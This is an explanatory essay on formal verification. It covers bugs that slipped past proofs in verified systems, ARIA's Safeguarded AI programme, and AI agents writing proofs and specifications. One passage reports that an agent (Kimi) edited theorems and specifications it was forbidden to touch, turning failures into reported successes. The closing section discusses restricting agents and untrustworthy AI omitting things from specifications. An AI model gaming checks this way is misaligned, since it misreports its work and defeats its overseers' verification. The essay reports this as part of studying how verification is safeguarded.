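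| System | Specification | Tools | Unverified connecting code | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

Most of the bugs were in the connecting code, typically a few hundred lines, that passes messages and files between the verified program and the operating system. Verdi's code, for example, crashed when only part of a client's request had arrived. When saving its state to disk, Verdi also destroyed the old copy before the new one was safe, so a crash in between lost data. Chapar's algorithm requires a reliable network, but Chapar used a network service that can duplicate messages, so a repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data.

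Nine of these eleven bugs could crash or hang a server, which is serious in systems whose main purpose is to stay available. IronFleet had the least unverified code and no bugs of this kind.

One of Verdi's bugs was in code generated from the verified part. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, this code ran out of memory for nested function calls and crashed. The proof did not account for memory limits, so the crash did not contradict it.

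The specification bugs were less visible. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, though its code did so anyway. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because an application could remove duplicates itself. They agreed to document it, which suggests that others could easily have misread the guarantee.

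A program in IronFleet's build system misread the prover's output when the prover crashed, and reported success. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries. A developer could therefore have "verified" a plainly incorrect program.

Fonseca and colleagues also examined 555 bugs reported over one year in four widely used systems without proofs. Twelve of them, about 2 percent, were in the protocols. Around 70 percent were in storage and management tools, which the verified prototypes mostly lacked. The proofs had eliminated the kind of bug that experts find hardest to avoid, but such bugs were a small share of what goes wrong in practice. The counts don't measure severity, however, and a protocol bug can corrupt data on every server at once.

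Proving only the design leaves more room for error. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification. Antithesis, which sells testing tools, argues that real Raft software is still only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the distributed-systems study supports it.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, the phone and the access point exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford published a proof that the handshake keeps this key secret and lets the two devices authenticate each other.

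In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a Wi-Fi device reinstall an encryption key it was already using. This resets a counter whose values must never repeat with the same key, which weakens the encryption. The attack affected nearly every Wi-Fi device in some way.

The proof was still correct. The key remained secret, and each side still knew the other's identity. But the model did not cover what a device did with the key after the two sides had agreed on it. No one had stated the assumption that a device installs each key only once.

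Manufacturers fixed the problem with software updates that enforce this rule, and old and new devices could still work together. In 2020 Cas Cremers and two colleagues published a more detailed model that includes key installation and the counters, and used it to prove that the patched protocol is secure.

### Where the failures came from

The table below sorts 25 bugs by origin. A specification bug is a wrong or missing requirement, and an environment-model bug is a wrong or missing description of the software's surroundings. An interface bug is in unproved code that connects the verified part to the rest of the system. The CompCert column leaves out crashes because the proof covers only programs that the compiler finishes translating.

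| Origin | CompCert, 2011 | Distributed systems, 2017 | Wi-Fi, 2017 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Environment model | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Unverified interface | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Tools | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Verified part, as modelled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two entries could be classified differently. Fonseca and colleagues count Verdi's memory crash as an interface bug, but it belongs under the environment model here because the verified code itself ran out of memory. The Wi-Fi flaw could also count as a missing requirement, but it seems to fit better under the environment model because nobody could have written that requirement without first modelling how the key is installed.

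Almost two thirds of the bugs were in the interface. That share partly reflects where people looked, since Fonseca and colleagues did not search for bugs in operating systems, hardware or the core of the provers. It also counts every bug equally, so the Wi-Fi flaw has the same weight as a crash in a research prototype, although it affected far more people than the other 24 bugs combined.

The zeros in the last row are a success for proof. Testers searched the verified parts hard and found no bugs, and seL4's developers removed 144 defects before the kernel reached outside users. Fonseca and colleagues explain that proof works because a verified component fails only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier misses the same mistake.

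Engineers could have found most of the 25 bugs before finishing a proof. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found, mainly by duplicating messages, interrupting disk writes and returning false errors. The kit can test the connecting code without the verified part. Giving a verifier a program that it should reject takes minutes and would have exposed the faulty build system. Csmith needs a working compiler to test, but the compiler doesn't have to be proved correct.

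Specifications can also be tested early. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with a simple counter's and proved that a single request could move the counter to any value. The proof used only the specifications, so IronFleet's developers could have done it before writing the server's code.

The environment-model bugs differ in how easy they were to foresee. The PowerPC limit is in the processor manual, and testing with a large enough program would have triggered the error. Simulating a server that had fallen far enough behind would have exposed Verdi's crash. Security researchers knew about timing leaks in 2009, but seL4's developers had no reliable description of the hardware to base a model on.

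The Wi-Fi flaw would have been the hardest to find by testing, because the standard itself allowed a device to reinstall a key, so a device that did this would have passed a conformance test. To find the flaw in 2005 rather than twelve years later, someone would have had to ask what happens after the handshake, and the proof gave them no reason to.

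## What changed when AI systems became good at proofs

People wrote the proofs for seL4, CompCert and the Wi-Fi handshake, and seL4's proof took far more work than the kernel itself. By 2026, AI agents could do much of this work in weeks. They improved faster than the main public programme on provable AI safety had planned for, so the programme rearranged its budget.

That programme, Safeguarded AI, belongs to ARIA, the British agency where Dalrymple worked when he led the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. It has £59 million in funding, began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027.

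### The £18 million that moved

In the programme's first thesis, from early 2024, researchers planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. They hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a gatekeeper, a verifier that checks everything the AI proposes.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists three areas of work. Teams in the first would build languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. In the second, one non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Teams in the third would use the gatekeeper in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

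ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals for the £18 million. In November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close, it cancelled the competition. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought he would probably have picked none of the applicants, because many of the capabilities they would have developed now seemed likely to arrive without ARIA's money.

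By May 2026 Nora Ammann was the director and had written a new thesis. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. The first is the speed of AI progress, which led ARIA to move the £18 million, about 30 percent of the whole budget, into the tooling area. The second is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with its software.

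Neither reason implies that world modelling failed. The money went to the area that designs the languages for world models, and Ammann wants those languages to cover physics, chance, software and neural networks in a single model. But part of the £18 million will pay for faster proof-checking and storage, so the transfer doesn't measure ARIA's spending on modelling.

Cybersecurity is now the first application. Dalrymple expected AI to change society sooner, so he wanted a field where researchers get results quickly, and he worried that more people would be able to mount sophisticated attacks. The seL4 helicopter trial had also shown that verified software can withstand attackers. A program needs a much smaller world model than a power grid does, so a sceptic might see the choice as a retreat, though this was not among Dalrymple's reasons. He suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration,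 to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use in place of dedicated wires.

Ammann still lists grids, medical devices and supply chains as later applications. But the programme's first results will come from software, so they will provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a grid or a patient well enough.

### What a person still has to read

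A proof checker catches an agent's faulty proofs, but not a wrong specification or world model. Ammann writes that as agents take over the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to audit carefully.

The same division of labour works for machines controlled by a neural network. Engineers can sometimes prove such a machine stable with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as the machine runs. For a ball rolling in a bowl, total energy is such a function. Friction can only reduce it, so the ball can never climb out if it starts with too little energy to reach the rim. Finding a Lyapunov function for a complicated system is very hard, but checking a proposed one is much easier. Ammann wants AI to search for these functions and a small, trusted program to check them. The check still assumes that the equations of motion are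 right, so the proof no longer holds if someone tilts the bowl.

ARIA is funding several kinds of tool to help people with the part that proofs cannot check. Authoring tools would let people and AI write models and specifications together, moving between ordinary language, diagrams and formal text. Other tools would help people state requirements they know only from experience or that are spread across several organisations.

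Auditing tools would look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions and show them to a person. For the battery that protects a grid, a good auditing tool might check what else disconnects when the frequency falls quickly, and so reveal that the solar panels had been left out. Ammann also plans run-time monitors as a last defence, to alert people when measurements stop matching the world model.

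Some of the difficulties have little to do with software. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the people exposed to it may disagree. A regulator also needs good reason to believe that a proof describes the system under review and not another version of it. Ammann has funded social scientists to work on both problems. In May 2026 these were all goals, so the thesis is better evidence of what ARIA's managers find difficult than of whether anyone can solve those problems.

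### Four weeks to verify Signal

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had verified the protocol's core code. The proofs cover libsignal, Signal's own library, as compiled for Arm processors running Linux. They show that messages stay secret, that the two sides authenticate each other, and that someone who briefly breaks into a device cannot read everything sent before and after.

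According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and experts reviewed every specification. Agents then wrote the proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for people to re-examine. The work took four weeks.

Sources differ on the proof's length. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives over three million lines. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives 1.2 million lines about the protocol and 5.3 million that match the machine instructions to it, or 6.5 million in total. Libnanews' *Signal* gives the same total and adds that these lines rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that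 people have to trust.

That is about 250 lines of proof for every trusted line. But at 100 lines an hour, which may be fast for formal text, one reviewer would still need 260 hours to read the 26,000 trusted lines. That is six and a half working weeks, longer than the whole project took.

The DeepMind team also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This tested the specifications as well as the agents, because a specification that was too weak would have missed the bugs. But the team knew what kind of bug to look for, so the test doesn't rule out a gap like the one in the Wi-Fi proof, where nobody had thought to model what happens after the handshake.

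The result assumes that the low-level cryptographic components are correct, and it doesn't cover the apps that use the library or the phones they run on. Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, told Wired that "there is a long distance to go" before the method could cover all software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*.

A separate public effort to verify Signal, called Signal Shot, began in April 2026. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, Signal runs it with the Beneficial AI Foundation, where Max Tegmark works on provable safety, and the group that develops Lean. Slides by Tegmark and colleagues (2026) divide the project into stages. In the first stage, people write abstract models of the protocol and its attackers, state the security properties, and start verifying individual functions. The modelling therefore begins at the same time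 as the proofs instead of being left until later.

Other projects suggest smaller savings. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified the part of the Move programming language that checks how programs borrow data. According to slides from the Lean FRO (2026), the proof had 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, which makes the work four to five times faster. Sergey still had to supply the new ideas, and one difficult part took two days.

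*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved the verified C compiler CompCert into Lean in six weeks. This was a port, so the agents already had a specification and a complete proof to follow.

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote about 132,000 lines to build verified programs that check the answers of other software. People review about 5,100 lines of specification, half of which restate the same requirements in a second language. The project also lists the programs that read the input and the code that prints the verdict among the things that must be trusted. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in unproved code of that kind.

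Proving still takes a lot of resources in some projects. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a method in which agents first turn the published standard into a formal specification, then state a theorem for every function, then prove the theorems. The proofs still take more resources than any other stage, although many agents can work on them at once.

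### Half the model answers were wrong

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that the main bottleneck is now checking that a specification matches what its user meant. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, most AI systems return 1, 2, 3, 4, but the user may have wanted 1, 3, 4, with both copies of the repeated number removed. A program for either reading can be proved correct, but only the user knows which reading is right.

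Experts also miss mistakes in specifications. Lahiri discusses one for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification requires every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it strong, but an empty result always satisfies it, as with the careless sorting specification.

An automated test found the error by changing the correct output for an input and checking whether the specification rejected the change. Across the whole set, automated tests found five faulty specifications or labels that the human reviewers had missed. These tests help only if they cover the situations that matter and the altered outputs resemble real mistakes.

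A larger study, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), looked at how well AI agents write specifications. It audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. For each problem, an AI reads a short English description, writes a formal specification, and proves it equivalent to a reference specification that a person wrote. The AI then writes the program and proves it correct against the reference. When the benchmark first appeared, the best AI systems completed all of these steps for one of the 161 problems.

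Sosso and colleagues ran three AI agents on all 161 problems, with more time than the original test allowed. They counted a specification as valid if it was a reasonable reading of the English, and as accepted if the agent could prove it equivalent to the reference.

| Agent | Valid specifications | Accepted by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) |
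| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 150 (93.2%) | 60 (37.3%) |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 140 (87.0%) | 46 (28.6%) |

These are each agent's best results over several runs, and Claude had one more run than the others. The gap between the columns comes mostly from flaws in the benchmark. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 references, and the benchmark's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. In 13 more problems, the agent's answer and the reference were based on different but defensible readings of the English.

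Many of the 80 errors were mistakes in using the formal language, most commonly writing "and" where the author meant "if". For example, a specification might require the list to be non-empty and the result to be its largest element. No program can satisfy this when given an empty list. The author meant that *if* the list is not empty, the result is its largest element.

Proofs exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. Claude wrote programs and proved them correct against 34 of the rest, most often when the error had made the specification too weak. Those proofs were sound, but they would have assured anyone relying on them only that the programs met a faulty specification.

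The 98.8 percent figure needs some care because the agents themselves judged whether their specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements, but the benchmark's creators checked only the verdicts on their own references. On its first run Claude found mistakes in ten of its own specifications, and extra instructions cut this to two. Each problem is also a single function with a short description, and none needs a model of the outside world.

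Claude's median cost was $0.25 for each attempt at writing a specification or a program and $1.17 for each attempt at a proof. These prices leave out the time that Sosso and colleagues and the benchmark's creators spent reading the results. So writing a specification is already cheaper than proving something about it, at least for small programs, but checking whether the specification is right remains expensive.

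The audit also showed why the AI must not be able to change the specification. In early runs, Kimi often changed parts of the file that it was not allowed to touch, sometimes adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove or rewriting the specification. Some of these changes turned failures into reported successes, until the researchers added a check that restored the original text. Dalrymple had argued that proof checkers give AI systems feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests. That is probably true, but only if the AI can't edit the theorem or its specification.

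### If proofs became a hundred times cheaper

The seL4 figures give a rough idea of how much work would remain if proving took almost no effort. The kernel took about 23 person-years, including 20 for the proofs and the tools behind them. The table reduces only those 20 person-years and keeps all the other work at its 2009 level.

| Work on seL4 (person-years) | In 2009 | Proofs 5 times cheaper | Proofs 100 times cheaper |
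|---|---|---|---|
| Design and prototype | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The two specifications | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C code | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Proofs and proof tools | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 22.75 | 6.75 | 2.95 |
| Share for design and specification | 11% | 38% | 86% |

If proofs took a hundredth of the effort, deciding what the kernel should do and writing it down would make up 86 percent of the remaining work. The whole project would still take about an eighth of the original effort, because the design would take as much work as before. Cutting the proof effort by another factor of a hundred would save less than a tenth of what is left.

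The 86 percent figure includes the prototype as part of specifying, since the designers used it to settle what the kernel should do. If the prototype were instead treated as ordinary programming, and agents sped up all programming a hundredfold too, the specifications would make up 71 percent of a much smaller total.

Proofs take less effort than design and specification once the effort they require has fallen about eightfold. The Move project's reduction was only four- to fivefold, which fits the cryptography team's report that proofs still take the most effort. Signal's reduction may well be more than eightfold.

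The 2009 figures do not list review separately. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, and the people doing the proof understood each change because they had run into the problem themselves. If agents did the proof, someone would have to read those changes and decide whether each one altered the kernel's intended behaviour. Assuming half a day per change, this would take about 1.1 person-years, more than five times as long as the remaining proof work. Design, specification and review would then make up 90 percent of the total.

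A kernel is also a favourable case, because its surroundings are a processor and some memory. The designers of a system that controls a grid would also have to build a world model, and no project gives a figure for that work. The shares would rise if people still did the modelling by hand, but might not if AI reduced that work too.

### Letting AI write the specification

AI may also reduce the work of modelling and specification, in which case the table's fixed rows are wrong. There is good evidence for part of this. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), people fixed the code and the public contract of each function, which states what the function promises to its users. An AI then had to write the intermediate specifications and all the proofs. People have to check only the public contracts and the assumptions, because the proof of a public contract fails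 if an intermediate specification is too weak, and the AI cannot prove a specification that is false.

AI can also find mistakes at the top level. Agents found faults in half of CLEVER's references, which human experts wrote. GPT-5.4 and Kimi together identified 77 of the 81 faulty problems in Claude's results, a count that includes one problem with a defective helper function. Agents from different companies can therefore check one another to some extent.

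In *QEDIA* (2026), a system for verifying quantum programs, a lead AI agent reads the source material, writes the specification and then checks whether the specification expresses the intended mathematics. This is fast, but an agent that has misread the source may make the same mistake when it reviews its own work.

Other systems ask the user as few questions as possible. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent with TiCoder. A few well-chosen questions can apparently replace a good deal of code reading, though the study used small benchmark problems.

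This mostly leaves people to choose between reasonable specifications. One CLEVER problem asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without saying whether a single-digit month is acceptable. An AI can point out the ambiguity but can't resolve it by thinking harder. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out every reasonable reading of 105 problems, it produced 290 specifications, and only 15 matched the references. The choice hardly matters for a date format, but for a medical device it might be between more false alarms and more missed emergencies, and patients and doctors would want a say in it.

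The world model, by contrast, has to match facts that nobody chooses, such as whether rooftop solar panels disconnect when the grid's frequency falls. An AI that has read the engineering literature might notice sooner than a tired engineer that a model omits this behavior. Benchmarks like CLEVER don't test for this, since each problem's description contains everything relevant. Whoever writes the model, someone has to compare it with measurements of the real grid, which means waiting for disturbances to occur.

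AI safety also has a problem of its own, because part of a proof's appeal is that it works even if the AI is untrustworthy. If the same kind of AI writes the specification, a subtle omission could allow the behaviour the proof was meant to exclude. Kimi's edits were crude and easy to catch, but a more capable system might leave out something reviewers would not notice.

Teams have responded by restricting what agents may change. The cryptography team stops agents from editing specifications, assumptions or code during the proof stage unless a person approves. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* treats the agents' own tests and reports as untrusted. Such rules protect a specification after people have agreed on it, but they do less while an AI is still drafting it. Ammann's plan needs AI that people can steer, even if they can't trust it blindly, and she leaves open whether to assume that leading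 models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.
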